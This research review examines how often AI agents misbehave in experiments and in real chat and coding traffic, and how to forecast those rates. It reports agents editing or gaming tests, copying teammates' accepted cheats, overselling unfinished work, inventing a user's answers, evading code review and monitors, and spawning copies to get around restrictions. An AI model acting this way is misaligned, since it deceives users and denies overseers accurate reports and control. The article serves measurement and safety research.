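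Agents edited the tests in three of the 52 runs with the forged permission, but in none of the 46 runs with no added information or the 104 runs that mentioned another agent. GPT-5.6 Sol edited them in two of its seven runs with a full command line, and seriously considered doing so in five of the seven. In seven runs with a narrower set of tools, it considered the edit once and never made it. Gemini 3.8 Flash edited the tests in one run and reversed the edit on the next turn. Claude Fable 5.1 never edited the tests, and usually rejected the permission because nothing showed that it came from someone entitled to give it.

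Each combination of model, message and setup had only two to seven runs, and two edits in seven runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 71%. The finding that other agents had no effect is also weaker than it looks, because two of the three setups explicitly told agents not to treat a peer's behavior as permission. *The Troy Moment* also counted only changes to the test file, so it would have missed the kind of cheating seen in Ozer and Nti's experiment, where GPT-5.6 Sol never touched the test file but rewrote its solution to fit the bad test.

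### Colleagues who cheat

Other agents had a far larger effect when they supplied working code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 submissions, mostly by GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test and were told not to write code specifically for the test inputs. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, where code that passed the visible tests was automatically labelled as accepted.

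Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 33% of agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team members that didn't read it cheated in 4 of 68.

In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, because agents working on a problem that is easy to cheat on would both see more cheats and cheat more afterward. In another experiment, Vaid avoided this by controlling how many accepted cheats the record contained.

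| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore made a large difference in these models. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

The example could work by signaling permission or by supplying a method, and there is evidence for both. Permission seems to matter, because adding one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying of identical code from 96% to 68%. Vaid also measured the internal activity of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was permitted). An accepted cheat scored 0.49 and the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. But 68% is still high for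 code that an audit had rejected, which suggests that the method matters too. When an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

Honest teammates could limit the spread of cheating if they spoke early. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted. Within a conversation, the habit also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had not. The difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

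Hearing about a cheat had much less effect than seeing one. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) put agents in 420 teams with a scripted teammate. When the teammate said nothing, 62.9% of agents cheated on their impossible tasks. When the teammate said that it had hardcoded the answer and that "everyone does it", 66.2% cheated. The rate was 55.7% when the teammate said it had left the bad test failing and explained why.

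Each agent in a team had a different task, so the teammate's message gave it no code to copy. The message came only after every agent had run its tests once, and by then most GPT-5.6 Sol agents had already cheated. Four of the seven models cheated almost always or never, whatever the teammate did. The teammate had a large effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which had not settled on whether to cheat by then. It cheated 78.3% of the time with a silent teammate, 98.3% with a cheating one and 45.0% with an honest one. Some agents also used the teammate's behavior as an excuse, and one told the user that it was "following the team's established practice".

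### Problems that belong to nobody

Working in a team can also give an agent less reason to report a problem. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient under $1,000, but it was impossible to do both. Either a single agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents.

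The teams' programs caught fewer cases. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on another task, so a more capable model doesn't always do worse in a team.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace the choice of lower costs over more detected cases to how agents behave in teams. Agents in teams were less likely to check the whole system, and more likely to ignore a problem they saw outside their own part, explain it away or leave it to someone else. This behavior could also affect honest reporting, although the choice itself is neither reward hacking nor deception. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and have the manager write down the safety requirements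 first.

### Pressure in real sessions

Researchers invented all the pressure in these experiments, and some of it would be unusual in ordinary work. Few users send a dozen increasingly urgent messages or threaten an agent with replacement. None of the experiments measures how often real users set deadlines, demand success or claim authority they don't have.

Users push back on agents in real coding sessions, such as those in SWE-chat, but pushback may not be a sign of pressure. A user who objects may be demanding a result, or may have noticed that the agent's report was false. In the second case, the agent's misbehavior caused the objection, which also helps to expose it. To count pushback as a trigger, a researcher would have to check that it came before the agent went wrong.

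The milder conditions in these experiments may be the more common ones. Many projects accept code when it passes the tests, and in Vaid's experiments, telling agents about this rule was enough to make them cheat. Vaid also points out that a cheat can spread from one agent to another through a code repository, as it did through the shared record. If a coding agent opens a project where someone has already written a special case to get past a failing test, it is in much the same position as Vaid's agents, even with a patient user and no deadline.

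## What has been measured in real traffic

In most of the experiments so far, researchers put agents in situations built or chosen to provoke misbehavior. Records of ordinary use show how often models misbehave when nobody has arranged the situation. The best figures for chat come from OpenAI, and those for coding agents come mostly from logs developers have made public.

### Rates in ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues measured misbehavior by GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT from March 12 to 26, 2026. They sampled about 700,000 conversations and had an older model, GPT-5 Thinking, grade the final reply in each. For the behaviors below, the grader could also read the model's reasoning, so it could catch statements that contradicted that reasoning. Rates are per 100,000 replies, and GPT-5.2's rates are included for comparison.

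| Behavior | What counts | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | Presenting something as true when the reasoning indicates it is not | 268 | 322 |
| Misrepresented completion | Claiming to have done the task or answered the question without doing so | 256 | 259 |
| Concealed uncertainty | Presenting uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244 | 247 |
| Lying about tools | Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 65 | 207 |
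| Calculator hacking | Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 35 |
| Claimed background work | Saying that work is going on in the background when it is not | 16 | 8 |

Each of the four most common behaviors occurred in 0.2% to 0.3% of GPT-5.4's replies. One reply can show several of them, so the share of replies with at least one is between 0.3% (if they always occur together) and 1.0% (if they never do).

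These figures are a fairly clean baseline for chat, because the sample excluded Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), business accounts and programs that call the model directly. But it also excluded conversations with attached files. Missing pages and unreadable spreadsheets may be among the more common triggers in chat, so the true rate for chat could be higher. ChatGPT also has its own tools, and lying about them was the behavior that increased most in absolute terms from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

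### What coding logs record

SWE-chat is a collection of real coding sessions from developers who installed a logging tool called Entire and published the logs with their code. The September 2026 version covers 589 users and 707 projects. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

In the Claude Code sessions, Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back on its work in another 45.7%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. Pushback includes reports that a fix didn't work, but also requests to undo something, details the user supplies late, and changes of mind. A small language model labeled the messages, and on a test set its labels matched those of human annotators 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback. Users often correct agents, but the pushback rate covers far too much to serve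 as a misbehavior rate.

SWE-chat also misses some of the sessions that went worst. If a user gives up and discards everything the agent did, the log never reaches the public project. Another language model rated the success of the sessions in the dataset at an average of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned and deserved a zero, the true average would be about 59.

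Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked more closely at what users objected to. They combined the first release of SWE-chat with sessions from another logging tool, 20,574 sessions in total. GPT-5.4 searched each session for breakdowns revealed by the developer's messages, and a second pass removed nearly half of these because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% to be genuine.

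The agent misreported its own work in 22.6% of the episodes (about 3,640, or 18 for every 100 sessions), usually by announcing success too early. Many of these may not be deception as defined here, because an agent can believe that its fix works. But the count includes only false reports that the developer noticed and complained about.

The same study allows a rough comparison between closer and looser supervision. Some of the developers used an agent inside a code editor, where they tend to work alongside it, and others used one from the command line, where they tend to hand over larger jobs. Tang and colleagues found 13.2 episodes of all kinds per 100 user turns in the editor and 5.1 on the command line, the reverse of what we might expect if delegating more work led to more misbehavior. Misreporting made up a larger share of the command-line episodes (26.7% against 20.4%) but was still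 less frequent there, at about 1.4 misreports per 100 turns compared with 2.7 in the editor.

This is weak evidence against the claim that agents misbehave more. A developer who watches less closely will catch fewer false reports, and a single command-line turn may cover much more work. The command-line sessions were also concentrated toward the end of the study, after the overall rate had fallen, so newer models may explain part of the difference.

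### Severe cases in 8,600 sessions

User complaints are an unreliable sign of deception, so another approach is to compare the agent's statements with its log. Zhang (2026) did this for the research group Transluce in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. The study covered about 8,600 sessions. Roughly 5,000 came from SWE-chat, and the rest came from Transluce's own use of coding agents.

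It measured overselling and monitor evasion. An agent oversells when its messages would lead a reasonable user to believe the work is more complete, or better tested, than the log supports. It evades monitoring when it weakens a check on its own work without the user's permission, for example by skipping a required review. Overselling is close to deception as defined here. Monitor evasion overlaps with reward hacking when the agent alters a test to pass it, but it also includes bypassing human reviewers.

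For each behavior, a language model judged sessions against a detailed rubric. To write the rubrics, Zhang's team gave Claude Fable a plain description of the behavior and some annotated sessions, then revised its drafts by hand. They tried each rubric on 100 random sessions and corrected it where the severe verdicts looked wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued as strongly as it could against every severe verdict and decided whether it should stand, and the team used the disagreements to revise the rubrics again. Claude Opus 5 did the final judging.

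A case counted as severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, such as unreviewed code going into production. In one severe case, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned an empty answer all 16 times. Each time, the agent made up a choice and saved it as the user's decision. The user then asked where the answers had come from. This kind of tool failure also produced the most dishonesty in Sethi and colleagues' experiment.

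In a milder case, an agent added a missing menu link to a website and listed it under "Verified working", although it couldn't log in to see the page. This counts as overselling under the rubric, but not as severe overselling, because the user could check by glancing at the menu.

The rates of severe cases were very different in the two groups of sessions.

| Severe behavior | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
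|---|---|---|
| Overselling success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The percentages imply about 86 severe cases of overselling in SWE-chat and only a handful at Transluce, so chance does not plausibly explain the gap. However, one SWE-chat user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit rules about code review. Without those cases, the rate would be roughly 1%, still far above Transluce's.

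That user's sessions illustrate how much trigger frequency can matter. An agent can evade a review only when one is required, and many coding sessions involve no review. Users with strict rules could therefore see more evasion than users with none, even with the same model. That difference would not show that the rules made the agents less trustworthy.

The gap suggests that the rate of misbehavior depends heavily on who is using coding agents and for what, but it doesn't show which difference is responsible. One group may have used different models, set different kinds of tasks or given clearer instructions. Zhang warns against comparing models with this data because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Of the three factors, trigger frequency, response rate or both could explain the gap. The gap also doesn't show whether agents are worse than chat assistants, since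 both groups used coding agents. But if the rate of severe overselling can differ more than tenfold between two groups of coding-agent users, no single figure can represent coding agents in general.

### Incidents without a denominator

Other evidence from real use comes from examples and reports. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that, while monitoring its employees' coding agents, it had found some disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or trying to upload files to the public internet. The main problem was an excessive drive to complete the task or seem to have completed it. OpenAI had found no sabotage or scheming.

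In one example, an automated process asked a model for the time hundreds of times, a situation few testers would think to build. The model eventually began replying with commands of its own, including one to delete the security keys on the machine. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack. Such examples can help researchers find new triggers, but they don't show how common the behavior is.

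Public complaints are more numerous. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, is an online collection of 3,607 user reports of agents misbehaving, mostly from public discussion sites and software bug trackers. A language model sorted the reports into categories, and one report can belong to several.

| Category | Share of reports | Number |
|---|---|---|
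| Overeagerness | 43% | 1,566 |
| Destructive actions | 17% | 622 |
| Unauthorized access | 7% | 237 |
| Reward hacking | 6% | 217 |
| Metric spoofing | 2% | 87 |
| Test tampering | 1% | 45 |

Another 1,555 reports fall under "other misalignment". Even if none of the reports in the last three rows overlap, they make up less than a tenth of the collection. These counts don't show that reward hacking is less common than destructive actions, because a user whose files disappear will notice at once and has good reason to complain, while a user whose agent has quietly weakened a test may never find out.

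Nobody has verified the reports, and the collection doesn't include a count of all the sessions in which an incident could have happened. The rate would be about 36 reports per 100,000 sessions if there were 10 million sessions, but less than one per million if there were 10 billion. Even with that count, we would need to know what share of incidents people report to estimate how often incidents happen. The number of reports can rise because agents get worse, because more people use them, or because complaining about them becomes popular.

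*Reward Hacking in the Wild* classifies 121 of its reports, or 3.4%, as severe. This is a share of complaints, so it is not directly comparable to Zhang's 1.8% for severe overselling, which is a share of sessions. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* has the same limitation. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, and 25 of them involved both deception and going beyond the agent's assigned scope.

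### Why the chat and coding figures can't simply be compared

ChatGPT misrepresented its work in 0.26% of replies, and severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. The first rate is per reply and the second is per session, so they can't be directly compared to judge whether coding agents are more dishonest.

The earlier formula for many steps can put both figures in the same unit. If each reply independently has a 0.259% chance of misrepresenting the work, the chance of at least one such reply in ten is 1 − (1 − 0.00259)^10, or about 2.6%. That is higher than the SWE-chat figure, which a conversation of seven replies would match. The true share of conversations with such a reply would be lower if these replies cluster in a few conversations, for instance where the user keeps asking for something the model can't do.

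Converting the SWE-chat rate from sessions to turns also removes the apparent gap. SWE-chat sessions contain about 13 user prompts on average, so a rate of 1.8% per session comes to about 0.14% per turn, roughly half the rate in ChatGPT. But an average turn in SWE-chat also includes almost nine tool calls and may replace an hour of human work, while a chat turn may answer one question. Whether agents look better or worse therefore depends on whether we count by turn, by session or by amount of work.

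The difference in severity makes chat look worse by comparison, because Williams and colleagues counted every misrepresentation, however minor, while SWE-chat's 1.8% includes only severe cases. The proportion of ChatGPT cases that would meet Zhang's standard for severity is unknown. If it were a tenth, for illustration, the rate for a ten-reply chat would fall to about 0.26%. SWE-chat's rate would then be about seven times the chat rate, but Transluce's would still be below it.

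For coding, the measured rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Tang and colleagues' broad definition gives 18 misreports per 100 sessions, about ten times the severe rate in SWE-chat. Part of the gap arises because their study includes additional sessions and counts honest mistakes.

Different methods give different results, even for one model from one company. OpenAI's earlier figure for deception by GPT-5.2 in production traffic was 1.6%. Williams and colleagues measured eight categories of misaligned action for the same model, some of them not clearly deceptive, and these total less than 1.0% even if the categories never overlap. Anthropic's internal figure for Claude Mythos Preview uses yet another unit and doesn't count false reports.

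The models and the available evidence also differ. The ChatGPT rates are for GPT-5.4, while Claude models wrote about 95% of the responses in the part of SWE-chat that Tang and colleagues used. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from differences between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The ChatGPT grader could read the model's reasoning but had few tool results to check it against. The coding judge had long records of commands and test results, which make it easier to prove that a claim is false. It was less reliable at noticing what an agent had left out, because that requires checking the entire session.

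A fair comparison would use the same model, definitions and grader on samples of both chat and agent traffic, and would report results per turn and per session. OpenAI has much of the necessary data. It evaluated GPT-5.5 separately on typical ChatGPT prompts and on internal coding traffic, and its system card for GPT-5.6 has separate forecasts for the two. But the coding traffic in both comes from OpenAI employees. If these employees differ from ordinary customers as much as Transluce's staff differ from the developers in SWE-chat, even a carefully matched comparison could give the wrong answer for the public.

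## How use has moved from chat to agents

The overall rate of misbehavior also depends on how much of all use is agentic. In mid-2025, very little of it was.

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* covered 1.58 million messages sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, according to the summary *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages and asked the model to perform a task in 40%, while the remaining 11% were mostly self-expression, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. Only 4.2% concerned computer programming. The share of messages related to work fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later, according to Gizmodo.

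People can ask for a task to be done without using an agent. For example, someone who asks for a cover letter usually gets it in one reply. The study also left out business accounts, where agents have since become much more common than among individuals.

### Growth in agents and in chat

OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025. By early 2026, OpenAI counted more than 2 million weekly Codex users, compared with more than 900 million for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reports that Codex had passed 5 million weekly users by June 2, and that about a fifth of its users were knowledge workers outside software development.

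In July, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for multi-step tasks, and began counting its users together with those of Codex. The combined total reached 10 million that month (The Next Web, *OpenAI's agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates*, 2026), about 20 million in August (虎嗅网, *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓*, 2026), and more than 35 million at the end of September (IT之家, *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景*, 2026).

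ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users by then, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Agents therefore had about 2.9% as many users as ChatGPT, up from 0.2% early in the year. Some of that increase came from adding a second product to the count.

ChatGPT also gained about 300 million weekly users over those months, roughly nine times as many as the agents did. OpenAI gave the same total of 1.2 billion on November 2, according to Sacra, so growth may have slowed since. Friar (2026) reports in *The Work Now Within Reach* that people on individual ChatGPT plans sent about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than in their first month. Friar doesn't say whether this average includes people who had stopped using ChatGPT, and leaving them out would inflate it. Agents are gaining share at OpenAI because they are growing at a faster rate than chat, not because people are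 giving up chat.

The available figures for Claude Code measure revenue and time instead of users. Its annualized revenue rose from about $2.5 billion in February 2026 to more than $14 billion in June, according to 虎嗅网. Growth then slowed to 5.2% over the four weeks to August 10, compared with 20.8% for Codex, according to a third-party tracker. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that coding agents are now active in more than twice as large a share of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

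### Agents for personal errands

People have also begun to use agents for everyday tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced Dots, which *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes as agents inside ChatGPT that retain context and keep working over time. At first, only subscribers to the Pro and Business Premium plans could use them (赛博禅心, *OpenAI年度发布会实录*, 2026). On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month (Fortune, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its user connects.

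Meta's competing agent is Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said on October 21 that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 35 million, because OpenAI counts weekly active users, while some people who set up a Muse account may never use it again. OpenAI's figure also covers only Codex and ChatGPT Work, not Dots.

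Sessions are harder to count for agents that stay on for weeks and sometimes act without a new message. A coding agent's run starts with a request and ends with a report, but these agents have no obvious point where one session stops and the next begins.

### The agentic share depends on the unit

The best data on this come from *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and university researchers. It compares Codex with ChatGPT by active users and output tokens (the text a model generates) over the 28 days to June 11, 2026.

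| Accounts | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

Among individuals, agents account for a negligible share of use when measured by users but about a sixth when measured by tokens, because the few people who use Codex use it heavily. By these figures, the average individual Codex user generated at least 20 times as many tokens there as the average ChatGPT user did in chat. In organizations, the average Codex user generated 8 to 10 times as many.

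Codex's share of tokens depends on whether it is averaged across users or calculated from their combined tokens. The average engineer in an outside organization generated 26.8% of their tokens with Codex, but Codex accounted for 88.3% of these engineers' combined tokens. The first figure gives every engineer equal weight, including the many who never opened Codex, whereas heavy users dominate the second. Among legal staff, the two figures were 1.9% and 17.6%.

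Some growth rates are also very high because use started so low. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that weekly Codex users at business customers grew 108-fold in legal departments between February and June, but fivefold in engineering. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that for organizations as a whole, the share of active users who used Codex rose from just above zero in August 2025 to about 17% in June 2026.

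The change can be even faster where there are few barriers to using agents. In OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams, Codex's share of output tokens rose from almost zero in January 2026 to about 20% in early April, then to roughly 75% within a month. OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, training sessions and colleagues who build the product, so other companies may take much longer.

SaaStr also reports a shift toward agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In an interview, OpenRouter's chief operating officer said that agents' token use there is overtaking people's, and that a single agentic task can use far more tokens than a hundred chats. Many of those tokens are text the agent has to read, such as descriptions of its tools. Counting that text as well as the output would make the agentic share look larger than in Johnston and colleagues'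 figures, which cover only output.

Agents' share of use can vary widely with the unit used to measure it, as an invented example shows. Suppose that of 1,000 sessions, 970 are chats and 30 are agent runs. An average chat has 5 turns, 0.5 tool calls and 2,000 output tokens. An average agent run has 10 turns, 100 tool calls and 100,000 output tokens.

| Unit | Chat | Agents | Agentic share |
|---|---|---|---|
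| Sessions | 970 | 30 | 3% |
| Turns | 4,850 | 300 | 6% |
| Output tokens | 1.94 million | 3 million | 61% |
| Tool calls | 485 | 3,000 | 86% |

All four shares are correct, but a misbehavior rate has to be weighted by a share measured in the same unit. The earlier invented example assumed misbehavior in 2% of agent sessions and 0.1% of chat sessions. Weighting those rates by share of sessions gives an overall rate of about 0.16%. Using the token share instead gives about 1.25%, roughly eight times the correct figure.

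The choice of unit therefore depends on the question. Session shares suit estimates of how likely a new session is to go wrong, and turn shares suit rates such as OpenAI's, which are per 100,000 replies. Tool calls come closer to counting the times an agent could take a shortcut. Tokens indicate how much text a monitor would have to read and roughly what the use costs. They are a poor guide to how many triggers a model meets, because a model that reasons longer produces more tokens on the same task without meeting more broken tests.

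None of these units measures how much work depends on an honest result. The time a person would need to do the same tasks would be a better measure, but researchers can only estimate it.

### Bigger assignments, but mostly short turns

Johnston and colleagues had a language model read users' requests to Codex and estimate how long each would take an experienced person. The share of individual users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

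These are shares of users, not requests. Someone who sends more requests is more likely to send a large one, so the shares could rise even if the typical request stayed the same size. The sample was also small, at 0.1% of individual accounts that had allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. But the median turn lasted only about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, according to a passage from the study quoted in the newsletter Latent Space.

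Most turns in a coding agent are therefore much shorter than the hours-long runs in which agents lose track of their instructions or give up on an oversized job. Those runs make up a small share of turns but a larger share of running time and probably of tokens.

The heaviest use is at OpenAI. On June 11, the median employee using Codex ran it for 2.5 hours. Employees at the 99th percentile averaged about 71 hours of agent work a day, which requires several agents running at once. Outside the company, about two-thirds of Codex users never ran two agents at the same time in the week that Johnston and colleagues examined.

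### Where the counts disagree

Each company sees only how people use its own products. Someone who chats with ChatGPT and writes software with Claude Code looks like a pure chat user to OpenAI and a pure agent user to Anthropic. Averaging the two companies' shares of chat and agent use would not fix this without data on how much each person used each product.

Johnston and colleagues' comparison also leaves out OpenAI's API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models. In early 2026, OpenAI said that its APIs processed more than 15 billion tokens a minute. Other companies' agents use some of those tokens, so agents' share of OpenAI's total traffic could be well above or below their share in its own apps. The Next Web also notes that every statistic in the Codex study comes from a company with a financial interest in promoting the product.

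The line between chat and agents is also blurred. Johnston and colleagues treat all Codex use as agentic and all ChatGPT use as conversational, though they acknowledge that neither is quite true. In one week in June, 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns used an external tool. Counting every turn that uses a tool as agentic would be too loose, since a single web search is not a series of actions. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* instead sorts agents by how long their turns last and how much a human is involved.

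Anthropic's *Economic Index*, a series of reports on how people use Claude, separates automation, in which the user hands over a task, from augmentation, in which the user and Claude work on it together. In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through its API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai, its chat site. Automation in this sense doesn't always involve an agent. For example, a program that sends Claude documents to translate one at a time counts as automation, even though Claude doesn't take a series of actions.

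The later reports don't show a simple move toward delegation. According to Anthropic's March 2026 report, augmentation rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both in API traffic and on Claude.ai, where it went from 52% to 53% of conversations. Automation in the API data fell sharply, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows are classified. Anthropic's June 2026 report groups ordinary chats with conversations in Cowork, an agent product, under the heading "Claude conversations", so its combined figures don't measure chat alone.

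Use can also shift heavily toward agents while the pattern on a chat site stays stable. According to The Decoder, coding was still the most common use of Claude in February 2026, at 35%, but it was moving from Claude.ai to the API, where Claude Code accounted for a growing share. When the people who delegate most move to a separate product, the remaining chat conversations can look as collaborative as before, or more so.

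## Why weights taken from chat traffic go out of date

A forecast of how often a model will misbehave depends on what people are expected to use the model for. Forecasters usually base that expectation on past traffic, so a forecast made when agents were rare gives them little weight, even if they have since become common. The size of the error depends on how the forecaster uses the traffic and on what has changed since.

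### The reweighting formula

As before, let Q be the distribution of test tasks and P the distribution of tasks in real use. To turn n test results into a rate for real use, count each result by the ratio of its probability in deployment to its probability in the test set:

estimated rate = (1/n) × sum over test tasks of (P(x) / Q(x)) × y(x)

Here y(x) is 1 if the model misbehaves on task x and 0 if it doesn't. The test draws task x with probability Q(x) and weights it by P(x)/Q(x), so on average the task contributes in proportion to P(x), as it would in a sample of real use.

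Nobody knows how likely a single prompt is, so forecasters use the shares of categories of prompts instead. In the earlier invented example, a model misbehaved in 2% of agentic tasks and 0.1% of chats, and 5% of use was agentic. If half of the test tasks are agentic, weights of 0.1 for those tasks and 1.9 for chats give the correct overall rate of 0.195%.

### How the weights fail

The share of each kind of use can change. If 40% of use is now agentic, the weights should be 0.8 for agentic tasks and 1.2 for the rest, and the correct rate is 0.86%. Updating the shares fixes the estimate if the test has enough tasks of each kind.

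A sample of 10,000 past conversations with only ten agent runs has too few of them to give a reliable estimate. Each run would need a weight of 400 (40% divided by 0.1%), so a single misbehaving run would add four percentage points to the estimate. If 2% of agent runs misbehave, there is an 82% chance that none of the ten does, and the estimate would then be about 0.06%. Either way, the estimate would be far from the true overall rate of 0.86%.

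The tasks inside a category can also change while its share of traffic stays the same. Suppose nine in ten agentic tasks are short bug fixes, where the model misbehaves 1% of the time, and the tenth is a day-long project, where it misbehaves 11% of the time. The average is 2%. If projects grow to half of all agentic tasks, the average rises to 6%, and the overall rate at a 5% agentic share roughly doubles, from 0.195% to 0.395%. A forecaster who tracked only the agentic share would see no change. Something like this may have happened with Codex, whose users have been giving it larger assignments. Splitting the category by task length would help, but the forecaster has to know in advance that length matters.

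When a kind of task is missing from the test, no weight can correct the estimate, because Q(x) is zero and the ratio is undefined. For example, OpenAI introduced its Dots agents in September 2026, so a sample of traffic from that summer contains no sessions with them. A forecaster can then only put limits on the rate of misbehavior. If the new kind of task makes up 10% of use and the model misbehaves in 0.2% of everything else, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 10.18%. Narrowing that range requires new tests or a good argument that the new tasks resemble some of the old ones.

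Even correct weights work only if a model treats a test task as it would treat the same task in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared test and real-use behavior for agents that ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these situations worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests made the models look worse than they were. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and performance moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. Weights can't correct for this gap because they only adjust for how often each task appears, and the error is in the test results themselves.

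### Splitting a change into mix and behavior

The overall rate of misbehavior can rise because people use the model for different things, or because the model misbehaves more often in a particular kind of use. Suppose agentic use in the invented example grows from 5% to 40%, while a newer model halves the rate of misbehavior in agentic use.

| | Agentic share | Agentic rate | Chat rate | Overall rate |
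|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.195% |
| After | 40% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.46% |

The overall rate rises by 0.265 percentage points even though the model got better at one kind of use and no worse at the other. Two sums separate the causes:

mix part = sum over kinds of use of (change in share × average of old and new rates)

behavior part = sum over kinds of use of (change in rate × average of old and new shares)

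The shift in mix raises the overall rate by 0.49 points. Agents gain 35 points of share at an average rate of 1.5%, which adds 0.525 points, and chat loses 35 points at 0.1%, which removes 0.035. The change in behavior lowers the overall rate by 0.225 points, because the agentic rate falls by one point at an average share of 22.5%. The net increase is 0.265 points.

Taking averages is a convention, and other choices give different splits. If we calculate the effect of the change in mix using the old rates, the mix adds 0.665 points and behavior removes 0.4. Using the new rates, the mix adds 0.315 points and behavior removes only 0.05. The total is the same, but a company advertising its improved model could make the improvement in behavior look eight times as large by using the old rates.

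The behavior part also depends on the tasks users give the model. The rate for a kind of use is trigger frequency multiplied by response rate, so if users wrote better tests and half of the triggers disappeared, the agentic rate would halve even if the model hadn't changed. Attributing a drop to the model requires running the old and new versions on the same tasks.

A forecaster who measured the new model perfectly, but on the old mix of tasks, would calculate a misbehavior rate of 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0.1%, or 0.145%. They would predict that misbehavior would fall by about a quarter, when in fact it more than doubles.

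### Replaying real conversations

Deployment simulation has this structure because a new model writes the next reply in old conversations. Williams and colleagues used a grading model to check the replies for 20 kinds of behavior, from disallowed content to false claims about finished work. The share of replies with a given behavior is the forecast. After the release, they graded the new model's real replies in the same way to see how far off each forecast was.

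Replaying real conversations largely avoids the problem of models recognizing a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort records into tests and real use, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of records from each set of conventional tests as tests. It labeled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

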